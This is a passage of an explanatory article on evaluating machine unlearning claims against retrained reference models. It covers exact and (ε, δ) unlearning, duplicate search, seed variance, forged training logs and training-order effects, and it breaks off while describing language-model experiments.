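# Evaluating Machine Unlearning Claims Against a Retrained Model

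## What an unlearning claim promises

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning whose methods change a trained model so that chosen pieces of its training data no longer influence it. A model consists of many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model performs well on a set of examples, the training data. Deleting an example from storage afterwards is easy, but it does not change the parameters, and nobody can tell from them what a single document contributed. One reason, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), is that each training step starts from the result of the previous steps, so an early example leaves some trace in all later updates.

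The sure way to make a model unlearn data is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. This is often far too expensive for large models, so unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result at lower cost. "The same result" needs a careful definition, because that definition determines what a developer promises by saying that a model has unlearned something.

Suppose a hospital trains a language model on 10,000 patient letters, and then 200 patients, with one letter each, withdraw their consent. Their letters are the forget set, F, an exact list of the training examples whose influence must be removed. The other 9,800 letters are the retain set, R. An unlearning method takes F and the original model, which was trained on all 10,000 letters, and returns the unlearned model. The unlearned model is compared with the retrained reference, which is a model, or preferably a set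 of models, that the hospital could have trained from scratch on R by the same procedure.

### Why people ask for removal

Requests like the hospital's do occur. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from UK Biobank, a medical database with half a million participants, telling researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used. Researchers had by then trained thousands of classifiers on the database. In Europe, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as covering trained models too, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still disputed.

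Publishers have other reasons to want data removed. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles as training data, a case cited in *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for large language models. Attackers also plant data in training sets. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) describes an attack on a spam detector in which planted emails, full of words that also occur in ordinary mail, led the detector to classify 60% of legitimate messages as spam. The operator of such a detector wants to remove the planted examples and all their effects.

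### Exact unlearning

Cao and Yang also named the field, and they already judged success by comparison with retraining. They measured "completeness", the percentage of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a system retrained from scratch give the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. For simple learning algorithms, they could reach full agreement by arithmetic. A naive Bayes spam filter, for instance, works from counts. If the word "prize" occurs in 40 of 100 spam messages and one of those 40 must be removed, the operator changes 40/100 to 39/99, updates the other counts in the same way, and has exactly the filter that retraining would produce.

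Neural networks do not allow this. Their training also starts from random parameter values and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data usually end with different parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that neither a difference nor a match in parameters shows whether two models had the same training data. Comparing the unlearned model's parameters with those of one retrained model therefore shows very little about whether the unlearning worked.

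Cao and Yang had dealt with randomness leniently, by counting unlearning as complete if the result agreed with any one of the systems that retraining might have produced. Ginart and colleagues set a stricter condition, and later definitions build on it. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned model has the same probability distribution as a model retrained on the retain set. In the notation of Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, let Θ_D be the random outcome of training on all the data D, and Θ_R the random outcome of training on R. Writing 𝓛 for "the distribution of", exact unlearning means

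𝓛(Unlearn(Θ_D, F)) = 𝓛(Θ_R) for every training set D and every forget set F inside it.

Suppose the hospital trained a thousand models on all its letters, each with a different random seed, and ran the unlearning method on each one. Suppose it also trained a thousand models on the 9,800 letters alone. Under exact unlearning, the two sets of models differ only by random variation, and no statistical test can do better on average than guessing which set a model came from. Full retraining satisfies this definition trivially. Bourtoule and colleagues found a method that takes less computation. They split the data into portions, train one model on each, and combine the models' answers, so a deletion request requires retraining only the model whose portion held the deleted example. The reference for such a system is the same split training without that example.

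Exact unlearning does not guarantee privacy. Ginart and colleagues observe that an operation that published the whole remaining dataset could still count as a valid deletion. Someone who has the models from before and after the deletion may even learn more about the deleted person than they could from either model alone. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) reports an attack of this kind by Chen and colleagues and notes that the standard deletion guarantees do not cover it.

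### Approximate unlearning

For large models hardly anyone achieves exactness. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives the usual reason for settling for less: when deletion requests need a prompt answer, complete retraining is infeasible. Approximate unlearning keeps the retrained reference and relaxes "the same distribution" to "within a stated distance":

Dist(𝓛(unlearned model), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ.

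Anyone making an unlearning claim has to choose a distance and a tolerance τ, and state both. Yoon and colleagues allow distances between parameters and between behaviours, such as the answers that two sets of models give to the same prompts.

Some plausible measures of distance from the retrained model can miss traces of the deleted data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) give a counterexample in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. In their linear model, each training example has its own parameter, which is zero if the example was absent from training and nonzero if it was present. An unlearning method that shrinks this parameter from 3 to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one. But the 0.001 still reveals that the example was used in training, because the parameter would otherwise be exactly zero. Their own method therefore adds enough random noise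 during training to hide what the correction leaves behind.

The noise leads to the form of approximate unlearning that most of the theory uses, which comes from differential privacy, a body of methods for limiting how much any single example can change the outcome of a computation. An unlearning method is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ, and

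Pr[retrained model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any property of a model, such as "names the diagnosis of patient 17". Under the first line, unlearning may not leave the property much more likely than retraining would, and under the second, it may not leave it much less likely. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ, normally tiny, is roughly the chance that this limit fails. Suppose 1% of retrained models name the diagnosis. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, at most about 2.7% of unlearned models may do so. With ε = 5 the bound is 148%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%. With ε = δ = 0 the definition becomes exact unlearning, as *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) notes. That paper reports on a competition at the NeurIPS conference and ranks methods by fixing δ at a small value and computing ε for each.

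Under the second line of the definition, if half of the retrained models can answer a question because the retain set also holds the answer, then with ε = 1 at least about 18% of the unlearned models must be able to answer it too. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as getting as close as possible to the output distribution of a retrained model, and infer that the unlearned model should reveal as little as possible about the forgotten data. Taken literally, their definition does not imply this, because when the retained data contain the same facts, a model that does not output them is further from the retrained model.

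Papers can use the same two symbols for different guarantees. Guo and colleagues require the inequalities for every dataset and every removed example, whereas the competition paper states them for one fixed dataset, one forget set and one learning algorithm. Neel and colleagues distinguish a guarantee about the model a company publishes from a stronger one that also covers everything the company stores internally. The reference also varies. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) requires only that the comparison hold against some certifying algorithm. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) similarly requires some retraining algorithm, and credits the definition to Ginart and colleagues. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) refers to "a suitable retraining procedure". This freedom helps with proofs, but a hospital patient would probably want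 to know whether the reference is the hospital's own training procedure or one designed to make the proof work.

Researchers also disagree about how much an approximate guarantee delivers. Guo and colleagues point out that a model trained with differential privacy already satisfies their definition for any single example, so the developer can answer a request to delete one example by doing nothing, because no single example had much influence on the model. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that this isn't forgetting, because differential privacy only keeps each example's contribution small, and forgetting requires a contribution of zero. Both are right under their own definitions, so a developer who cites either should say which definition they are using.

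All of these definitions make the target depend on the remaining data, which is a practical obstacle for anyone who no longer has that data. Suppose a training procedure returns the largest number in a list. The lists {3, 9} and {7, 9} both give 9. After the 9 is deleted, retraining gives 3 for the first list and 7 for the second, but a method given only the trained model and the number to delete cannot tell which is correct. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves more generally that methods using only the model and the forget set cannot, in general, both come close to retraining and keep the model useful. The proof uses a different measure of distance from the (ε, δ) one.

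### Three claims that share one word

Everything so far concerns influence removal, the claim that the model is as if it had never been trained on the forget set. The hospital would make this claim by saying that its model now behaves like one trained on the 9,800 letters.

The hospital might instead say that its model will no longer disclose the contents of the 200 letters, whatever a user asks. This is output suppression, a claim about the system's outputs. A filter on the answers or further training that teaches the model to decline can achieve it. Bogen and colleagues call removal and suppression "fundamentally different goals", and Ren and colleagues sort the whole literature on language models by which of the two a method is meant to achieve.

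A third claim is that a model has lost an ability, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. No set of documents corresponds to that ability, which the model may have pieced together from many chemistry texts, most of them harmless. The boundary of the ability is a matter of policy. Yoon and colleagues ask whether the model should withhold only step-by-step instructions or also the broader chemistry behind them. They place the WMDP benchmark in this category. It counts lower accuracy on questions about biological, chemical and cyber security topics as success. Without a forget set, there is no retain set to retrain on. A developer could list dangerous documents and retrain without them, but that would test only the influence of those documents, and the model might still have the ability.

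Output suppression can succeed completely while influence removal fails, most clearly when a model refuses every question. Suppose an examiner asks the hospital's models 100 questions about the 200 letters. The original model answers 90 correctly. Retrained models average 15, because some of the facts also appear in other letters and a few are easy to guess. The hospital then adds a rule that replaces every answer from the original model, on any subject, with a refusal. The score drops to 0, so suppression is perfect on this test.

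The refusing system fails badly when compared with retrained models, which attempt answers and get 15 right, and also answer questions about the other 9,800 letters. It also fails the (ε, δ) definition. Let S be the set of systems that refuse everything. The hospital's system belongs to S with probability 1 and a retrained model with probability 0, so the first inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. Only δ = 1 satisfies this, and at δ = 1 any system meets the guarantee. The refusal rule also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so anyone who switches the rule off gets the 90 correct answers back.

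A model can also produce unwanted outputs after the influence of the unwanted data has been removed. Bogen and colleagues consider a developer who removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and retrains. The new model never trained on those images, but it may still produce pictures that resemble Spiderman, because generative models combine what they learned from other data. Complete removal would therefore not satisfy a rights holder who wanted no such pictures.

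### The case for an explicit reference

Yoon, Jun and No build their position on this gap. They hold that a claim of influence removal needs a comparison with an explicit retrained reference or, where full retraining is out of reach, with a proxy reference, meaning a stated substitute whose limits the developer also states. They add a demand for tests of derived capabilities: abilities or habits that a model acquired from the forget set and that show on tasks outside it. (They would also reserve the word "unlearning" for claims of this kind, which is a separate dispute.)

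The argument for the second demand is that training on a set of examples can also improve a model's general abilities. Worked solutions to mathematics problems, for instance, may make a model better at mathematics in general. Questions about the examples cannot detect such a gain, so a developer can block the answers and keep the benefit. The unlearned model must lose the ability if models retrained without the forget set lack it, and should keep it otherwise.

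This position paper argues from a definition and uses other people's experiments as support. The definition comes from earlier work by Cao and Yang, who introduced the comparison with retraining, and by Ginart and colleagues, who stated it in terms of distributions. One objection is that many users only need the model not to reveal something. Yoon and colleagues largely agree, and consider non-disclosure a valuable and often sufficient goal where exposure is the only risk, provided nobody presents it as removal.

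Their view is less comfortable for developers who want to honour a deletion request and lose nothing by it. Benchmark designers often require the model to stay useful after unlearning. On this view, the unlearned model should be as useful as the retrained reference, which may be less useful than the original model, and a method built to preserve an ability that came from the forget set is keeping some of that set's influence instead of removing it.

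## Building a retrained reference model

Retraining on the retain set involves several decisions, each of which can change the outcome of the comparison. The hospital has to decide exactly which letters to remove, find any copies among the letters that stay, repeat the original training in every other respect, and do all this more than once.

### Fixing the forget set

Before running any unlearning method, the hospital lists the 200 letters as they appeared in the training data. If it edited the list afterwards, it could drop the letters that a method handled badly and make the same model look better. The entries have to be training examples because developers often split one document into several pieces, or join several documents into one, before training. A list of patients' names would not specify which pieces to remove.

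Developers often have to use judgment in deciding what belongs in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues consider a person who wants their photographs removed from the training data of an image generator. The developer could remove only the portraits, or also the family pictures, or even pictures where the person appears in the background. A wider forget set leaves less data for training the reference model, so the unlearned model must forget more to match it. Developers can't determine the right boundary by measurement, so they have to state the one they used.

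### Searching the retain set for copies

Suppose doctors forwarded half of the 200 letters to colleagues, and the forwarded copies are among the other 9,800. In the earlier example, the original model answered 90 of 100 questions about the letters and the retrained models averaged 15. With these copies in the retain set, the retrained models would do about as well as the original on half of the questions, raising their average to about 52. If every letter had a copy, they would average about 90, and an unlearning method that did nothing would match them.

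In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) found that MMBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. Most questions recur with their answer options in another order. When a researcher picks 1,000 rows at random and splits them into a forget set and a retain set, about half of the forget questions also end up in the retain set.

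The search for text to delete needs to cover near-copies as well as exact matches. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. They collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) whose second half a model could reproduce exactly when given the first half. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact matches, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers checked a few of these at random and found near-copies of each in the training data. When they deleted any passage that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a target, the figure fell to about 1%. Much of what the models could still complete was predictable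 text, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that passage.

Small changes of wording do little to reduce memorization. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial sequences of 100 tokens into books and trained a model further on them. They then ran a membership inference test, which predicts whether a sequence was in the training data, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test scored 0.59 after a single copy and 0.90 after ten identical copies. With ten versions that each had four tokens replaced, it still scored 0.87. Common cleaning tools delete only exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, so a few well-spaced replacements are enough to keep a near-copy in the data. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* reports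 that text with 10% of its content changed still has 60–80% of the effect of an exact copy.

Paraphrases and translations share even less wording with the original, but *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. A search that was adequate for a small model may therefore be too narrow for a large one, so the hospital should also search by meaning.

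Even a careful search will miss some copies. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained on a dataset before and after duplicates were removed. Among sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original dataset, removing exact duplicates cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2%. It made no difference for sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because valid definitions of a duplicate differ and any fast method overlooks some. People can also plant copies on purpose. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who adds copies of someone else's data to a training set and then asks the developer to delete them. Even if the developer retrains from scratch without the copies, the originals are still in the training set, so the model fails a check for the deleted content and the attacker can accuse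 an honest developer of cheating.

When the hospital finds a forwarded copy of a withdrawn letter, it should normally move the copy to the forget set, because the patient withdrew consent for the letter, not just one file. A letter in which another patient mentions the same illness is a separate source and can stay if its author consented. Close paraphrases are harder to classify, so the hospital should record how it treated them. It must also use the same enlarged forget set when it runs the unlearning method. Otherwise the reference models would be trained without the copies, but the method would be applied only to the original letters, and it would fail because of that mismatch.

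### Repeating the training run

The reference should differ from the original model only in its training data. If the original was trained on each of its letters eight times and the reference on each of its letters only three times, the original would probably score higher on questions about all the letters. Someone who looked only at questions about the forget set would mistake this advantage for the influence of that set. Different learning rates, model sizes or text-cleaning rules confound the comparison in the same way.

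Removing data means the retrained run can't match the original in both the number of steps and the number of passes through the data. If the hospital trains in steps of 100 letters and makes three passes, it needs 300 steps for 10,000 letters but 294 for 9,800. It can keep the three passes and accept fewer steps, or keep the 300 steps and show each remaining letter slightly more often. The difference is trivial here, but if the forget set were half of the data, the hospital would have to choose between three passes in 150 steps and six passes in 300. It makes sense to follow whichever rule set the length of the original run, and to report that choice.

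Training usually has several stages, and the reference has to go through all of them. A developer may first train a model on general text and then on example conversations, so that it answers questions politely and declines some of them. If the forget set was part of the general text and the reference skips the later stage, it will answer differently from the unlearned model for reasons unrelated to the forget set. If the forget set entered only at the later stage, the developer can start the reference from a copy of the model saved just before that stage. This takes much less compute, but it doesn't work if the same documents were already in the general text.

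Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to report where the reference came from and whether its settings matched. For the hospital, a useful record would include the forget list, the search method and the copies it found, the version of the training program, all settings and random seeds, and the saved model from which each run started. Without this record, an outsider cannot tell whether any of the 200 letters were in the reference's training data. The same difficulty could arise in court. Bogen and colleagues discuss an AI company that retrains a model without an artist's work to show that the work did not cause a similar-looking output. They warn that copies and derivative works in the remaining data make this very hard to establish.

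### Why one retrained model is not enough

Training involves random choices, so two retrained models can differ even though they learned from the same data. Developers control these choices with a random seed, a number that determines all of them in a run. The retraining spread is how much retrained references differ from one another because of this randomness, and measuring it requires more than one reference.

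Suppose the hospital trains five references with different seeds, and they score 46.5, 47.2, 48.1, 48.9 and 49.3 on a test. An unlearned model that scores 49 would seem 2.5 points off if the hospital had trained only the first reference, but almost perfect if it had trained only the last.

The five scores have a mean of 48.0 and a standard deviation of about 1.16. If scores follow roughly a bell curve, the range that should contain a sixth retrained model with 95% probability is

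48.0 ± 2.78 × 1.16 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 48.0 ± 3.5,

or about 44.5 to 51.5. The factor 2.78 is larger than the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the square root allows for the uncertainty in the mean. With only two references, say those that scored 47.2 and 48.9, the same calculation gives a useless range of about 29 to 67. With very many references and the same standard deviation, it would narrow to about 45.7 to 50.3 but no further, because that much variation belongs to the training procedure itself.

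An unlearned model that scores 55 is probably different from a retrained one. A score of 49 shows much less, because many other models can also score within the range for retrained models. If the original model scores 51, a model that has unlearned nothing passes. Two models can also reach the same total by answering different questions correctly. If a developer can adjust the strength of its unlearning method, it can stop as soon as the score gets close to 48, whatever has happened inside the model. To support a claim of equivalence, the hospital would have to choose in advance a difference small enough to ignore, then show on several tests that the real difference is smaller. Formal tests on many models are better suited to supporting such a claim.

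The unlearned side of the comparison varies too. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), Lanyon, Finke and colleagues point out that researchers often train one original model and run an unlearning method on it several times. They trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. If a researcher trains I original models and unlearns each of them J times, the variance of the average score is

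(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I,

where σ²_train is the variance due to the original model's seed and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the unlearning run. Increasing J shrinks only the second term. For a method called UNSIR, the two variances of accuracy on the forget set averaged 38.6 and 22.9, in squared percentage points. Ten unlearning runs from one original model therefore leave a standard error of about 6.4 points, whereas one run from each of ten original models brings it down to 2.5.

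The retrained models in that study usually varied less than the unlearned ones, so the hospital may need more original models than references. Differences between seeds can also grow during unlearning, as *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found with four seeds of a language model. The computation needed for each seed depends on which training stage has to be repeated. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on a small unlearning benchmark in about ten minutes, so using several seeds is practical there. Repeating the full training of a very large model takes far more computation.

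### Whether retraining is the right target

Yoon and colleagues consider an objection to their own position, that even a perfectly built reference may produce outputs the person who requested deletion dislikes. A retrained model that lacks the deleted fact may invent a plausible answer, which could be worse than the truth. It may also still produce what someone wanted removed, as in the Spiderman example. Bogen and colleagues describe a real case, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they include people's own photographs, such as those taken at Disney World, and the model can still produce a recognizable Mickey.

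If a model that never saw the 200 letters would invent a diagnosis for patient 17, an unlearned model that also invents one has not failed to unlearn, because it behaves as it would have without the letters. A correct diagnosis is also legitimate if the model learned it from a letter that the patient's sister allowed the hospital to use.

This defends the definition, but it does little for a patient who only wants nobody to learn the diagnosis. That patient needs output suppression, wherever the information came from, and should ask for it explicitly. So should a hospital that wants its model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Someone who objects to their letter being used in training without consent may not care what the model outputs, so for them removal is the relevant goal. The law has treated these two goals separately before. In 2019 the European Union's Court of Justice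 ruled that Google should hide certain search results on request, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data.

### What one study required of its reference

Khan and colleagues used a retrained reference throughout but wrote that it "is not a gold-standard oracle". They reasoned that the retain set may contain information related to the forget set, that the reference depends on one particular way of training, and that other models trained on the same retain set could be equally valid. They trained models to answer questions about images using low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The reference started from the same ready-made model as the original and was trained further in the same way, but on 900 questions instead of 1,000.

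They required three things before interpreting any unlearning score. First, the original model must have memorized the forget set. Its accuracy must be at least 15 percentage points higher than the reference model's on the forget questions and within 3 points of it on the retain set, and no forget question may have a duplicate in the retain set. Second, the scoring program must tell right answers from wrong ones. Third, the training program must work as intended.

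The forget questions gave these results:

| Model and benchmark | Original correct | Reference correct | Gap in points | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MMBench | 99% | 81% | 18 | yes |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 95% | 77% | 18 | yes |
| BakLLaVA, MMBench | 100% | 80% | 20 | yes |
| BakLLaVA, ScienceQA | 98% | 77% | 21 | yes |
| Qwen, MMBench | 100% | 82% | 18 | yes |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 99% | 85% | 14 | no |
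| LLaVA, MLLMU-Bench | 18.9% | 6.2% | 12.7 | no |

The 15-point limit is a choice, as the authors say, and every row would pass if it were 12. They had a better reason to exclude MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark about invented people, because the original model had learned so little of it that differences between unlearning methods would have been about as large as the sampling error on 100 questions.

The scoring condition matters because a poorly written scoring program can hide memorization. One lenient rule accepted an answer if the correct letter appeared anywhere in it. When the researchers left the answer options out of the prompt, an untrained model scored 87% under this rule for the correct letters and 84% for deliberately wrong ones. The rule also reduced the 18-point gap on MMBench to 4 points. To test the training condition, the researchers put known mistakes back into their own program.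 Correct training raised accuracy on the forget questions by 31 points more than on unseen questions. This advantage fell to 2 points with one pass through the data instead of the intended number, and it disappeared with an error in the part of the text used for learning. Both faulty runs finished without an error message.

In the five settings that passed, Khan and colleagues produced 234 unlearned models with six methods. They measured each model's distance from the reference by adding the differences in accuracy on the forget and retain sets. The references still answered 77–82% of the forget questions, so an unlearned model could easily score too low on them. On MMBench with LLaVA, training on random wrong answers gave the lowest forget accuracy of all methods, but at the highest learning rate it also left the model furthest from the reference, at a distance of 1.49, where 0 is a perfect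 match. Of the 234 models, 64 fell below 70% accuracy even on the retain set.

Among the other 170, unlearning brought 132 closer to the reference's accuracies than the original model was. But 159 of the 170 ended up further from the reference in their internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Reordering the answer options also brought back some of the forgotten answers. The researchers trained LLaVA with the options in several orders. Of the ScienceQA forget questions that the unlearned models then got wrong in the usual order, they got 25% right in every other order, compared with 6% for the reference. On MMBench the figures were nearly the same, at 9% and 7%.

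The finding about activations is harder to interpret than the one about returning answers. Khan and colleagues trained only one reference for each setting, with the same seed as the original model, so nobody knows how far apart the activations of two retrained models would be. They also note that this distance grows with the size of any change to a model, whatever its direction. Training a few more references with other seeds would show whether the 159 models are further from the reference than retrained models normally are from one another.

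## Can retraining define a single correct result?

Two lines of theoretical work challenge the use of a retrained model as the standard. One shows that a developer may be able to reach the same parameters with or without the forget set. The other shows that an unlearning method's effect can depend on the order of the training data. These results could mean that the target is undefined, that some methods cannot guarantee reaching it, or that nobody can tell from a model's parameters whether a method has reached it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

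### Forging a training record

Developers usually train a neural network on small groups of examples called minibatches. At each step the training program computes a gradient for every example in the minibatch, which is the direction of parameter change that would increase the model's error on that example fastest. It then moves the parameters a little against the average of these gradients. If w_t stands for the parameters at step t, b for the number of examples in the minibatch and η for the step size, then

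w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇L(w_t; x_i).

A minibatch affects a training step only through its average gradient, so two different minibatches with the same average gradient lead to the same parameters. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use this fact to fake a deletion.

Suppose the hospital kept a log of its training run, with the parameters after every step and the letters used in it. An auditor can check any step by loading the earlier parameters, repeating the computation with the listed letters, and measuring the distance between the result and the next logged parameters. Computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the auditor has to accept a small distance. A dishonest hospital could replace every logged minibatch that contained a withdrawn letter with a minibatch of retained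 letters that has nearly the same average gradient. The log would then appear to record a training run on the retain set alone, even though the hospital had not changed its model.

Large minibatches make such substitutes easier to find, because their averages lie close to the overall average. If σ² is the variance of a single example's update, summed over all parameters, the probability that a random minibatch's update lies at least a distance a from the mean is at most σ²/(ba²). Two minibatches that both lie within a of the mean are within 2a of each other. Thudi and colleagues use this bound to prove that forgeries exist for any nonzero tolerance, but a tenfold smaller tolerance requires minibatches a hundred times larger for the same bound. In their proof, the forger can draw unlimited new examples from the same source. They show that almost any dataset is part of some larger dataset that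 can be forged, but not that anyone could forge the log for the hospital's particular 10,000 letters.

They also tried it on a small classifier of handwritten digits. To replace a step that used the example to be deleted, they drew many random minibatches without it and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the forged parameters were about 10⁻⁶ away from the real ones. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) reports that using forged logs changed the results of membership inference tests for at most 1.2% of the digit images and about 11% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

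### Whether a forgery would survive an audit

The auditor will compare even an error as small as 10⁻⁶ with the error of an honest log. Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, required exact agreement. They derived conditions under which no other set of examples can produce a recorded step. Every step they sampled met them, including steps the earlier method had classed as forgeable.

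An auditor can realistically demand exact agreement only with the original hardware and software. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, therefore measured how much honest recomputations differ. For a digit classifier with minibatches of 1,000, the largest differences were about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ on another type. The errors in the forgeries by Thudi and colleagues were ten to a hundred times too large to pass as rounding noise.

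When Suliman and colleagues replaced whole minibatches, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than those of honest recomputation, or 100 times larger with bfloat16, a less precise number format. Replacing a single example worked better, but unreliably. With standard precision, the error ranged from about ten times the honest level to nearly 100,000 times. With bfloat16, it sometimes fell to the honest level. A forger has to replace the example in every pass through the data, and a single conspicuous step can expose the forgery. Early in training, the model still gets the example badly wrong, so its gradient is large and hard to imitate.

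The auditor still has to set the error limit correctly. In one test with rounding variation switched off, recomputation on the same processor gave no error, but on another processor it gave an error of 10⁻⁶. An auditor who accepted errors only up to 10⁻⁸ would have rejected that genuine log, but a higher limit makes forgery easier.

Forgers could also invent examples instead of searching through existing ones. For simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Suliman and colleagues prove that no two different examples with ordinary class labels have the same gradient. For larger minibatches they prove that infinitely many exact forgeries exist if

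d·b > h·(d + b),

where d is the number of input values per example and h the number of units in the first hidden layer. This requires fewer hidden units than examples in the minibatch. They forged a minibatch of 32 digit images for a network with only 8 hidden units, with an error of about 10⁻⁷. But the solutions can contain pixel values that no real image has, and they conjecture that finding valid ones may be computationally infeasible.

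*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that examples whose gradient is within ε of a target are rare. The volume they occupy shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of input values and r counts certain directions in which the gradient hardly responds to changes in the data. In linear regression r is 2, so with 12 input values a tenfold smaller ε makes the bound 100,000 times smaller. Rarity alone does not stop a forger from finding such examples, because the forger searches for them deliberately. Dixit and colleagues argue that forged examples would look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect, but this helps only an auditor who can inspect the data.

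All these defences need the training log. An auditor with only the final parameters has no steps to recompute and, as Thudi and colleagues rightly argue, cannot establish deletion. They conclude that developers should prove which procedure they ran. *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes this approach using zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, and adds protections against two known forging attacks. Thudi and colleagues caution that a developer could correctly run a computation on forged minibatches, so the auditor needs evidence of where the data came from as well as proof of the computation.

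Thudi and colleagues go further and argue that unlearning is not well defined at the level of parameters. That follows if "unlearned" means "has parameters that training on the retain set could produce", but not under the definition by Ginart and colleagues, which compares probabilities. Suppose training on all letters leads to a small region of parameters in 1 run out of 100, and training on the retain set leads there in 1 run out of a billion. Both can reach the region, but a method that put 1% of its unlearned models there would be easy to tell from retraining. Thudi and colleagues reply that a forger could choose minibatches with suitable probabilities to make the two distributions match. But the forger would then no longer be drawing minibatches as the hospital originally did, and the retrained reference must come from the original procedure.

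### When the training order changes the result

The other challenge applies even when the developer is honest and has a perfect log. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He, Goyal and Arora study local unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to make the model worse on the forget set. Local methods need little compute because they don't use the retain set. They also don't account for the order in which the model learned its data.

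The theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than training examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another trains on B and then on A. At each stage a penalty keeps the parameters near their previous values, so the two models end up different. Both then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent on the squared error. Let X be the matrix of inputs for those examples and Δ_t the difference between the two models' parameters after t steps. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the correct answers and leaves

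Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ_0, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

Every step stretches the part of the difference that lies along the forget examples and leaves the rest unchanged. The proof then shows that the training order almost always creates some difference along those examples. After a certain number of steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is therefore at least

C · (1 + ρ)^{2t},

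where C and ρ are positive numbers that do not depend on t. Eventually the two models are so far apart that they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

A small example shows what this involves. Suppose a linear model predicts how long patients stay in hospital, and the forget set is one patient from dataset A who stayed ten days. The model that learned A first predicts 9 days for this patient. The model that learned A last remembers the patient better and predicts 9.5. If each step of gradient ascent increases the error by 10%, the predictions develop like this:

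| Steps of gradient ascent | Learned A first | Learned A last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 days | 9.5 days | 0.5 |
| 15 | 5.8 days | 7.9 days | 2.1 |
| 22 | 1.9 days | 5.9 days | 4.1 |

If a retrained model predicts 6 days, matching that prediction takes about 15 steps for one model and about 22 for the other. A developer who does not know the training order therefore cannot tell how many steps to use.

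The example also shows a weakness in the theorem. Gradient ascent on a squared error has no natural stopping point, so even a single model will eventually move past any retrained reference. The exponential bound therefore describes runs that may already have gone on too long. Yu and colleagues recognize that developers avoid such runs, and used experiments to test whether language models diverge within the first few steps.

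### The experiments with language models

The researchers trained two Qwen and three Llama models, ranging from about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, in four stages. The stages taught the models to follow instructions, answer questions about invented authors, solve school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K, and refuse unsafe requests. The refusal data was the forget set. The researchers kept the other three stages in the same order and placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusal data with gradient ascent or one of two related methods, NPO and SimNPO.

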